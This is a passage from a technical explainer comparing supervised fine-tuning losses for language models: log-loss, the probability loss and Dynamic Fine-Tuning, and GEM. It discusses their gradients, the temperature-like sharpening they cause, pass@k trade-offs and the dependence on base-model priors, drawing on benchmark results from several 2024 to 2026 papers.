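### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the probability loss from reinforcement learning. There the model writes its own responses, and a reward r(y) scores each response y. The policy gradient, the average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x) over responses that the model π writes to problem x, gives the change in parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. Fine-tuning uses a fixed reference response y* instead, but its gradient can take the same form:

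$$-\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)\;=\;-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{y=y^*\}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The two sides agree because the model writes y* with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the denominator. Read as reinforcement learning, log-loss gives a reward only for an exact copy of the reference, and the reward is one over the copy's probability. Wu and colleagues hold this hidden 1/π responsible for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning or DFT, multiplies each token's log-loss by the token's probability:

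$$\ell_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t .$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the software treats the factor as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient is then −p ∇log p, and since ∇log p = ∇p / p, this equals −∇p, the gradient of the probability loss. DFT and the probability loss are therefore the same training procedure. Without the stop-gradient, the program would minimise −p log p, which rises with p until p reaches about 0.37, so training would further lower the probability of every token below that level.

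The results made the method popular. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public maths dataset, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and sixteen runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log-loss | DFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
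| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

In a further experiment, closer to answer-checked data, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 100,000 questions four times each and was then trained on the roughly 140,000 correct responses. Log-loss scored 23.97 and DFT scored 35.43, compared with 32.00 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Log-loss did better than DFT on factual questions. It raised accuracy on the Natural Questions dataset from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent.

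The reinforcement-learning reading mostly describes the new loss rather than adding an argument for it. It rewrites the log-loss gradient in an equivalent form, so it can't expose a defect that the ordinary gradient lacks. The 1/π factor is an effect of the notation, and *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which derives a variant of DFT, states that the log-loss gradient on the logits stays bounded. A token with a probability of 0.01 has an implicit reward of 100, but the model would produce it only once in a hundred tries, so the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.99. Removing the 1/π also leaves the model rewarded for copying the reference, including the "13", rather than for reaching a correct answer.

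The derivation applies to whole responses, but weighting each response by its full probability, as the derivation directly implies, left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.75, slightly below the untrained model, because such probabilities are tiny (about 0.00003 even for the sixteen tokens of the apple solution). Weighting each token by its own probability instead gave a score of 31.58. Wu and colleagues say their analysis "serves solely as a theoretical lens".

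*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers a theoretical argument for the probability loss. It treats fine-tuning as maximising a lower bound on the expected reward and proves that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than the one for log-loss whenever the model gives the reference responses unequal probabilities. But the theorem applies to the DFT objective for whole sequences, which failed in practice, and a tighter bound at the current parameters doesn't guarantee a better model after many steps. The justification for the probability loss therefore has to come from its gradient weights and from experiments.

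### Where full minimisation leads

The gradient weights describe single steps. Suppose instead that training continues until the loss can go no lower, on the three-token blank whose true probabilities q are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected loss is Σ qᵢ(1 − pᵢᵃ)/a. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one token to another must leave it unchanged, so qᵢpᵢᵃ⁻¹ has the same value for every token. Solving for pᵢ gives

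$$p_i\;\propto\;q_i^{\,1/(1-a)}\qquad\text{for } 0<a<1 .$$

With a = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of the true probabilities are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. At a = 1 the derivation breaks down, because the expected loss is now 1 − Σ qᵢpᵢ, which is linear and has its minimum at a corner. Putting all the probability on A gives an expected loss of 0.30, while using the true probabilities gives 0.46. The minimum is at the same corner when a is above 1.

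| Exponent a | A | B | C | Equivalent sampling temperature |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (log-loss) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 (probability loss) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column refers to temperature. When a program generates text, it can divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Comparing exponents shows that a fully trained model from this family behaves like a fully trained log-loss model at the lower temperature T = 1 − a. The probability loss has a = 1, so it corresponds to T = 0, which means always taking the most probable token.

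The developer loses calibration and variety among samples. The model assigns a probability of 91 or 100 percent to something that happens 70 percent of the time, and its second and third choices become rarer or disappear. Of these losses, only the one at a = 0 is strictly proper, but an extra term can make the others strictly proper too. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the corrected family, in which the observed token's probability enters as before and a sum over powers of all the probabilities offsets the incentive to exaggerate. For the probability loss, the corrected version is 1 − 2p plus the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is the Brier score.

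Fine-tuning usually stops far short of the minimum, so the table shows which way each loss pushes the model more than where the model ends up. Progress under the probability loss also depends heavily on the starting point, because that loss isn't convex in the logits. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, badly overrating B, the average pull on A's logit is 0.69 under log-loss and 0.005 under the probability loss. Both losses would eventually make A the most probable, but a short run under the probability loss may barely raise A's probability.

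Measured changes in token probability go in the expected direction. Wu and colleagues found that log-loss raised token probabilities across their training set, mainly the low ones, whereas DFT left more tokens near certainty and more near zero. The tokens it pushed towards zero were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens from 64 held-out medical examples into five groups by their probability under the base model and tracked them through DFT training. The more probable groups went almost to certainty, and the least probable group went towards zero. They describe a loop in which a likely token gets a larger weight, which makes it likelier and increases its weight further.

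Their fix is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the base model. With fixed weights wᵢ, the loss is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to qᵢwᵢ, which breaks the feedback loop. If the base model already has the true probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, training stops at 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 instead of continuing to 1, 0 and 0. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change raised the share of problems solved in at least one of sixteen attempts by 14.76 percentage points.

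### A loss that flattens

Log-loss can also reduce variety, even though its minimum is calibrated. When a dataset has one solution per problem, it contains only one continuation at each point, and the loss on that sample is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 1. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm this reduction across several model families and attribute it to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

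*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GEM, a loss designed to resist this. (This Li is not the first author of *Beyond Log Likelihood*.) The paper's example is the sentence "I like coffee". When log-loss raises the score of "coffee", it lowers the score of every alternative, including reasonable ones such as "tea", in proportion to its probability. GEM mostly lowers the scores of the strongest competitors. In the part of the gradient that lowers scores, it replaces the model's probabilities with a sharpened copy proportional to p^(1/β), where β lies between 0 and 1. As the observed token gains the lead, its sharpened probability soon approaches 1, so the gradient shrinks early.

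GEM's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are proportional to qᵝ. With β = 0.7, the value used in the GEM experiments, the probabilities for the blank are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. This distribution is flatter than the true one, whereas the power family produces a sharper one. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as log-loss computed at a changed temperature, so training with GEM also builds a temperature change into the model. They add that real fine-tuning stops early, and GEM can then end at different parameters from log-loss with the temperature adjusted afterwards.

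Li, Qiu and colleagues classify GEM as "strongly prior-leaning" because it keeps the main peaks of the distribution and avoids overfitting. But by their own definition, which is based on gradient weight, GEM belongs in the opposite class. Its weight on the observed token is 1 minus the sharpened probability, which is even closer to 1 than under log-loss for an unlikely token and even smaller for a dominant one. So although GEM stays near the base model, it does not learn mainly from likely tokens.

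In the original experiments, GEM produced more varied outputs than log-loss with almost no reduction in single-attempt accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and measured an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with log-loss. Single attempts at the HumanEval programming problems succeeded 32.6 percent of the time with GEM and 32.7 percent with log-loss. Given a hundred attempts per problem, the GEM model solved 82.5 percent and the log-loss model 75.5 percent. The average drop on six general benchmarks was 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with log-loss.

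### One attempt and several

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Sharpening should help pass@1 and hurt pass@k for larger k. Suppose there are three ways to attack a problem, A, B and C, and only B works. A calibrated model solves the problem 20 percent of the time in one attempt and 59 percent of the time in four. With a = 0.5, these figures fall to 7 and 26 percent, and with a = 1 the model never solves it. If A is the way that works instead, the sharper model is more likely to solve the problem, even with a single attempt.

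*Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the losses under matched conditions, training Qwen3-4B-Base for one pass over UltraFeedback. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@4, in percent, for one training seed.

| | MATH-500 (maths) | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1 / 71.2 | 45.5 / 71.6 | 46.1 / 72.5 |
| Log-loss | 28.0 / 54.9 | 44.2 / 69.6 | 44.7 / 65.8 |
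| DFT | 47.7 / 59.6 | 64.1 / 70.0 | 57.2 / 63.6 |
| GEM | 22.2 / 47.7 | 22.9 / 46.3 | 26.4 / 52.1 |

DFT leads log-loss by 12 to 20 points at one attempt. It gains much less from extra attempts, so at four attempts its lead shrinks to about 5 points on MATH-500, nearly vanishes on HumanEval+ and becomes a deficit on MBPP+. On all three benchmarks, DFT at four attempts is worse than the model before any fine-tuning. GEM does badly throughout, which is hard to reconcile with its original results. The two studies differ in base model and length of training, so the cause is unclear, but flattening evidently has drawbacks in some settings.

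The same study suggests that fine-tuning doesn't have to trade off first-attempt accuracy against variety. Its own method keeps log-loss on the observed token and adds a penalty when the model loses the base model's preferences among the other plausible tokens. This method scored 54.6 and 80.5 on MATH-500. *LP-SFT* (2026) also uses log-loss on the observed token and matches the base model's relative probabilities for the remaining alternatives. It scored 49.6 and 77.5 in the same comparison.

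Some of DFT's reported advantage may come from sharpening that a developer could get by lowering the sampling temperature, without retraining, particularly when the training data is the model's own correct output. Wu and colleagues generated their answers at temperature 1, as did Li, Qiu and colleagues for maths. At that setting a calibrated model regularly emits its less likely tokens, while a DFT model behaves as if the temperature were lower. Neither main comparison tests the log-loss model at a lower temperature. Sharpening can't explain the whole advantage, since Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 on MATH-500 and DFT still led by 20 points. But in that case DFT only matched the untrained model, so it led because it avoided the damage that log-loss did.

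The pattern looks different again on long reasoning traces. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes over 46,000 problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and generated outputs at temperature 0.6.

| | Average maths accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.2 | 0.15 |
| Log-loss | 48.5 | 0.31 |
| DFT | 48.4 | 0.29 |
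| GEM | 49.3 | 0.66 |

Here DFT did no better than log-loss and its entropy was only slightly lower, and the model's outputs became *more* varied after training with any of the three losses. The result covers one base model and one dataset, but the setup is much closer to current practice with reasoning models than training on UltraFeedback or the short solutions in NuminaMath. It is a reason not to assume, without testing, that DFT's large gains carry over to long traces.

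### If only the answers count

A developer might reply that none of this is a real problem, because the test grades only final answers, nobody reads the token probabilities, and a model's overconfidence about the word "Altogether" harms no one.

This is partly true. For exponents below 1, the fully trained model still ranks tokens in their true order, so its top choice is the right one. *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (2024) derives Bayes consistency for this range, the same guarantee about error rates that log-loss has. Variety is also useless at many positions. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that preserving it at fixed conjunctions and structural tokens is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added a reward for entropy at every token to log-loss, entropy rose but success within 32 attempts did not. Limiting the reward to the 20% of tokens with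 the highest entropy, which tend to be words such as "wait" and "alternatively", raised average accuracy on three science and general-knowledge tests from 50.4 to 52.3.

The reply fails at the positions where the solution can branch, because the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that end in it. Suppose the training data contains three approaches to a problem. The most common, with probability 0.4, leads to the wrong answer 8, and the other two, with probability 0.3 each, lead to the correct answer 7. A calibrated model answers 7 in 60 percent of samples, so a majority vote over many samples gets the problem right. After full minimisation with a = 0.5, the model answers 7 in 53 percent of samples, and the vote still works. With the probability loss, the model makes the most likely choice at each token, so it always picks the most common approach and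 gives the wrong answer 8.

Variety also matters if reinforcement learning follows, since that stage can reward only solutions the model sometimes produces. Accuracy was up to 9.57 points higher when reinforcement learning started from the model that Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned with frozen weights than when it started from models fine-tuned with rival methods. Wang, Gu and colleagues report an average gain of 5.0 points at that stage for their entropy-preserving method.

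A developer who wants only the single best attempt can still train with log-loss and lower the temperature when generating. It is harder to get varied, sensible attempts from a model trained with the probability loss. Raising the temperature can bring back alternatives that training has made unlikely, but at the limit of this loss the model no longer preserves their relative probabilities, so a high temperature brings back gibberish along with the sensible alternatives.

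## Starting from a pretrained model

The probability loss helped a great deal in some comparisons and not at all in others. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how good the base model's prior already is for the task. They argue that when the prior is good, a short training run does better to make likely tokens more likely than to raise the probability of unlikely ones, and that the reverse holds when the prior is poor. They call the range from poor to good priors the model-capability continuum. Their conference poster associates the strong end with extensive pretraining data and the weak end with little or none.

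Sharpening can improve accuracy because small chances of error compound over a solution. If a solution takes twenty decisions and the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9 each time, it gets all twenty right in 12 percent of samples. Raising each probability to 0.97 increases this to 54 percent, although the model has learned no new choices. But wherever the model's most probable choice is wrong, sharpening makes the right choice there less likely, and in the limit it makes success impossible.

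The claim is about the path training takes, not the minimum of the loss. Suppose a blank has two possible tokens and the training data always contains the same one. Log-loss and the probability loss then have the same minimum, with all the probability on that token. If the token starts at a probability of 0.8, 100 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the logits raise it to about 0.95 under both losses. If it starts at 0.01, the same steps raise it to 0.93 under log-loss but only to 0.012 under the probability loss.

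In this example the probability loss is never faster than log-loss, even from the good start, so any advantage must come from its effect on other tokens. All tokens share one set of parameters, and under log-loss the unlikely ones contribute most of the gradient. If those tokens are mostly quirks of wording, a short run will mostly teach the model to copy them, and may damage better behavior it already had.

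### Mathematics, medicine and letter puzzles

To measure the prior, Li and colleagues took the average probability that a base model gives to the tokens of the training solutions. They then trained models with each loss for one pass over three kinds of data:

- **Mathematics:** 67,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT.
- **Medicine:** 23,000 examples of medical reasoning from a dataset called m23k.
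- **Puzzles:** 40,000 computer-generated puzzles built on letter art, in which ordinary characters form the shapes of large letters. Li and colleagues take this format to be absent from pretraining.

| Task and model | Mean token probability | Before fine-tuning | Log-loss | Probability loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Maths** (five benchmarks) | | | | |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
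| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| **Medicine** (ten benchmarks) | | | | |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 22.7 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| **Puzzles** (exact matches) | | | | |
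| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

(The medical figures are plain averages of the ten published scores, which differ a little from the averages printed in the paper.)

In maths, the probability loss leads to scores 4 to 16 points higher than log-loss, which barely improves the two Qwen models. In medicine, the two losses are never more than 2.3 points apart, and each is ahead in some cases. Models trained with the probability loss solve none of the puzzles. The average similarity of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers to the right ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, falls from 44.92 to 10.15 with the probability loss and rises to 82.48 with log-loss.

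LLaMA-3.1-8B is used for all three tasks, and which loss works better for it depends on the task. "Capability" here therefore means familiarity with a kind of text, so the same model can be strong on one task and weak on another.

The puzzles also supply the best evidence that the optimization path matters. After training, Li and colleagues measured the mean token probability on the training set again. Log-loss had raised it more than the probability loss had, even though the probability loss is designed to maximize it. So the probability loss can't have failed on the puzzles because it has the wrong minimum. The token probabilities started near zero, and one pass was too short for the probability loss to raise them much.

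Li and colleagues also varied the exponent a in the loss (1 − pᵃ)/a from 0.1 to 10. On maths, accuracy rose with a until about 1 and then levelled off. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at a = 0.1, the setting closest to log-loss, and fell quickly as a approached 1.

Two more tasks fit the pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was pretrained heavily on code, averaged 63.6 on four programming benchmarks before fine-tuning, 74.7 after fine-tuning with log-loss and 77.8 with the probability loss. For the weak end of the continuum, Li and colleagues used instructions in seven languages with little text online, including Wolof, Yoruba and Nepali. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 7.1 to 16.1 with log-loss and 11.5 with the probability loss, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.7 to 16.2 with log-loss and 13.3 with the probability loss. They placed both tasks on the continuum by the likely contents of the pretraining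 data and the models' initial scores, not by mean token probability.

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, by a separate group, re-ran the three main tasks and got almost the same maths results, with 23.46 for log-loss and 35.84 for the probability loss on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two losses were again close on medicine. On the puzzles, however, log-loss took Qwen2.5-7B to only 0.78 percent exact matches, compared with 35.20 in the original run. The model could learn the task, because a version of log-loss that gives less weight to positions where the model is confident reached 47.66. The probability loss again solved no puzzles, but log-loss's 35-point lead in the original run looks fragile, and log-loss evidently does not guarantee learning from a weak prior.

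The same group trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of reasoning and general data. The probability loss gave a higher maths average (13.09 against 9.73), but log-loss gave a higher general average (34.79 against 33.37). Using either loss for the whole run on mixed data therefore means accepting a lower average in one of the two areas.

### Larger models

If a good prior favours the probability loss, its advantage should grow with model size when the training data stays the same. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with each loss on about 140,000 general instructions. They compared the two versions of each model on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses. When the results were corrected for response length, the version trained with the probability loss won 41.0 percent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6 percent at 7 billion and 57.5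 percent at 14 billion.

The learning rate, which scales each step of training, also changed with model size, falling from 5 × 10⁻⁵ at 3B to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 7B and 10⁻⁶ at 14B, and the batch size fell from 8 to 4 to 2. Smaller batches mean more steps in one pass over the data, and the number of steps times the learning rate roughly indicates how far training can move a model. This product is the same for the 7B and 14B runs and about twelve times larger for the 3B run. The rise from 49.6 to 57.5 between 7B and 14B is therefore decent evidence for an effect of size, but the rise from 41.0 to 49.6 between 3B and 7B could just as well come from gentler training.

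On maths, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that the probability loss's lead grew with each increase in size. They again lowered the learning rate for the two largest models, though only by factors of 2.5 and 5. The trend is suggestive, but they tested no larger models, so their experiments don't show how far it continues.

Training with log-loss can also work better when the base model is stronger. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only log-loss to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,480 answer-checked traces. The 14B model improved across maths, code and science, while the 1.7B model gained little or got worse. The paper didn't test the probability loss, which might have done better still. But a strong prior doesn't prevent a model from learning with log-loss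 when the data is good.

### What mean token probability measures

Mean token probability takes little compute to calculate, and Li and colleagues suggest that developers use it to guide their choice of loss. They warn that it can diverge from real capability when a model is miscalibrated or confidently wrong.

LLaMA-3.1-8B is at the strong end of the table, with a mean token probability of 0.80 on maths solutions, but before fine-tuning it scores only 0.91 percent on the maths benchmarks. Some of that failure is probably due to formatting, since a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions. But the 0.80 measures only how well the model predicts the tokens of existing solutions. Much of a solution consists of copied numbers, repeated symbols and stock phrases, which a model can predict without being able to choose the next step.

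The average token probability also doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. Suppose every token in one dataset has probability 0.5, while in another half the tokens have probability 0.99 and half have 0.01. Both datasets have a mean of 0.5, and under log-loss both have an average gradient weight of 0.5. Under the probability loss, the average weight is 0.25 on the uniform dataset but 0.01 on the split one, so the model will learn almost nothing from the split dataset. A developer would do better to look at the whole distribution of token probabilities, and to check whether the model's top choices are right where they differ from the data.

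The experiments also don't show where one loss overtakes the other. The three tasks cluster around 0.01 to 0.07, 0.50 to 0.59 and 0.76 to 0.81, with nothing in between, and they also differ in format, subject and how Li and colleagues scored them.

### Sampling temperature

Li and colleagues sampled the maths answers at temperature 1 but generated the medical and puzzle answers at temperature 0. Training with the probability loss sharpens the model's outputs much as lowering the sampling temperature does. This can improve scores on the maths tests but can do little in medicine, where the temperature was already 0. The difference in temperature may explain part of the contrast between the strong and middling tasks.

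A comparison by Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) in *InfoSFT* helps separate the two effects. They trained three of the same base models for one pass over 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, using either log-loss or DFT (the equivalent of the probability loss), and tested them at temperature 0. The table shows their results on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, beside those of Li and colleagues at temperature 1. Each cell gives the result for log-loss, then for the probability loss.

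| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.5 / 65.3 | 61.6 / 59.2 | 81.1 / 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 / 68.5 | 53.4 / 65.4 | 84.4 / 83.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 17.6 / 25.3 | 24.0 / 15.5 | 57.4 / 29.6 |

At temperature 0, the probability loss's 23-point lead on the 1.5B model becomes a 2-point deficit, and its 8-point lead on LLaMA becomes an 8-point deficit. It keeps most of its lead only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a second benchmark, made up of AMC competition problems, log-loss was ahead for all three models at temperature 0. The two groups used somewhat different amounts of data and, for the two larger models, different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact. But for two of the three models, most of the probability loss's apparent benefit seems to have come from less random sampling.

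The remaining evidence gives some support to the capability claim, but not to mean token probability as a measure of capability. All three models have almost the same mean token probability on maths solutions, yet their accuracy on MATH-500 at temperature 0 before fine-tuning was 33.2 percent for the 1.5B Qwen model, 52.8 percent for the 7B Qwen model and 3.2 percent for LLaMA. The probability loss did better only for the 7B Qwen model, which had the highest initial accuracy. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but initial accuracy looks like a better guide than mean token probability to when the probability loss will help.

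A developer can also sharpen a model's predictions after training with log-loss. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models with ordinary log-loss and froze the result. They then trained small multipliers that strengthen, weaken or reverse parts of the fine-tuning update, only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.84 on maths and the 7B model 43.60, about 5 and 6 points above DFT. Unlike a lower temperature, the multipliers can undo parts of what the model learned. Still, the models had evidently learned something useful from log-loss training that their ordinary scores did not reflect.

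Sharpening favors outputs that were already likely under the base model, but it can still change the model's probabilities a lot. When Wang, Salzmann and colleagues compared the two losses, DFT moved the model's predictions further from the pretrained ones than log-loss did.

### How hard the data is and how much there is

The continuum does not include dataset size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied size and difficulty together. They used log-loss to train Qwen2.5-Math models on sets of 1,000 to 128,000 maths solutions, using solution length to sort them into seven bands of difficulty. At every dataset size, an intermediate difficulty worked best, and this difficulty rose as the dataset grew. The stronger base model could use a wider range of difficulties.

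They repeated the experiment with difficulty defined as the base model's average log-loss on the solution, a direct measure of prior strength. With little data, the best difficulty band was 0.6 to 0.8, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 0.5. With more data, it moved to 1.2 to 1.4, a probability of about 0.27. Log-loss can therefore work on text to which the base model assigns low probability, provided there is enough of it.

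Liu and colleagues explain this with a bound from learning theory that, unlike the classical theorems for log-loss, includes the pretrained start. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\text{training loss}\;+\;C\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi_{\text{after}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{before}})}{2n}}\;+\;C\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\text{test data},\text{training data}).$$

Here n is the number of examples, C is the largest value the loss can take, and π_before and π_after are the distributions of the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. The parameters are treated as random because training has random elements. The square root grows as fine-tuning moves the parameters away from the pretrained ones, and shrinks as n grows. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training problems differ from the test problems. Hard examples may require a large change in the parameters, which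 makes the square root large when the dataset is small. If the test is hard, training on easy examples makes TV large and leaves the model unprepared.

The bound helps interpret the results but does not prove them, since it does not imply that harder data always requires a larger move. It also requires a loss with an upper limit, which log-loss has only if the model's probabilities stay above some fixed positive value.

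Liu and colleagues tested DFT on synthetic arithmetic word problems, whose difficulty they set by the number of operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned it for three passes over datasets of varying size and difficulty, and tested it on problems with two to twenty operations. DFT was less sensitive to difficulty than log-loss, and did better when the problems were too hard to learn from a small dataset. As the dataset grew, DFT stopped improving sooner than log-loss, which overtook it.

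These results agree only partly with the continuum. Li and colleagues would predict that log-loss does better on unfamiliar material. In the arithmetic experiment, it did better when data was plentiful but worse when data was scarce. This is probably because the arithmetic model already had skills to lose. Log-loss training on a few very hard problems made it worse even on easy ones, so a loss that makes the model learn less from the hard problems also does less harm. On the letter puzzles, the models started at zero, so they had no skill at the task to lose.

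However, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for log-loss and 10⁻⁵ for DFT. The lower rate alone would reduce both the damage from scarce data and the benefit from plentiful data, which is much like the pattern they found. Until someone repeats the comparison with learning rates tuned for each loss, it is better evidence that dataset size matters than that DFT handles scarce data well.

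### The maths data behind the strong end

All the main maths results at the strong end come from training for one pass on NuminaMath solutions. Li and colleagues cut training examples at 3,072 tokens and answers at 4,096, so an average DeepSeek-R1 maths trace would not have fitted.

One pass over the training data may be too little when fine-tuning with log-loss. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long traces for 640 steps in each run. The model scored 48.0 percent on the AIME 2024 competition after one pass over 20,480 traces, and 61.7 percent after eight passes over 2,500 traces.

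They also found that NuminaMath solutions are poor training material for a good model. The solutions are typically short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. After eight passes over about 20,000 of them, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 74.8 percent on MATH-500, down from 77.8 before fine-tuning. Step-by-step solutions to the same problems by Qwen3-32B, without the long exploratory reasoning, raised the score to 82.4. If the data is worse than what the model would write unaided, a loss that puts little weight on tokens the model gave low probability has an obvious advantage, due as much to the data as to the prior.

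Poor data can't be the only explanation. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four sets of solutions to the same roughly 34,000 problems.

| Who wrote the solutions | Log-loss | DFT | Lead of DFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model itself, keeping correct answers | 22.74 | 37.06 | 14.3 |
| The model itself, with repairs by GPT-5.2 | 19.60 | 34.06 | 14.5 |
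| NuminaMath | 16.72 | 31.28 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 23.26 | 30.02 | 6.8 |

DFT wins on all four, including the model's own answer-checked solutions, which fit the model's prior better than any other text could. DFT's lead is smallest on the solutions that another model wrote from scratch, as the continuum would suggest, but it is no larger on the model's own solutions than on NuminaMath. Qian and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so these leads include any gain DFT gets from sharpening alone.

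A strong prior seems to favour the probability loss mainly when the training text contains tokens to which the model rightly gives low probability. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with short, clean labels. Both models already answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, yet log-loss beat the probability loss by 95.0 to 93.4 percent for the 14B model and by 91.0 to 86.2 percent for the 7B model. Li and colleagues list this test at the *weak* end of the continuum and a copy with some deliberately wrong labels at the strong end, although the base models and the questions are the same. If a task's place on the continuum depends on its labels, then prior strength alone doesn't determine which loss wins.

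## Wrong and arbitrary tokens in solutions whose answers are right

So the training text matters as well as the prior. Li and colleagues say that the unlikely tokens in maths solutions "act primarily as noise to the strong model". But their "noise" includes false steps, arbitrary wordings and the teacher model's habits, and a developer would want to treat each differently.

### False steps, wordings and habits

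A false step, such as "13" in the apple problem, makes the reasoning wrong. Suppose 95 percent of the training solutions have "12" at such a point and 5 percent have "13". The developer wants "12" every time. After full training, a log-loss model samples "13" 5 percent of the time, while a probability-loss model never does. This is label noise in the strict sense, and here the probability loss has the better minimum.

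An arbitrary wording is one of several good choices. If solutions open with "Altogether", "First" and "So" in 40, 35 and 25 percent of cases, none of these openings needs correcting. A model trained with log-loss learns those proportions because log-loss is strictly proper. A model fully trained with probability loss opens every solution with "Altogether", the most common opening.

A habit is something the teacher does nearly every time, whether or not the problem calls for it, such as opening with "Okay, so" or checking each sum twice. Habits are among the most regular patterns in the data, so statistically they are the opposite of noise. A model fully trained with either loss will copy them. In a short run, a model trained with the probability loss will hardly learn a habit to which the base model assigns low probability. This could help or hurt, since the developer may have wanted to transfer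 a habit like double-checking.

Variety does not bias log-loss. Suppose the base model's probabilities p for the three-token blank already match the true probabilities q of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average log-loss gradient is then p − q = 0, because the updates from single examples cancel over many examples. Under the probability loss, the average upward pull on token i is pᵢ(qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ), or +0.112 for A, −0.068 for B and −0.044 for C. Training therefore starts to shift probability from B and C to A, even though the model's probabilities were already correct.

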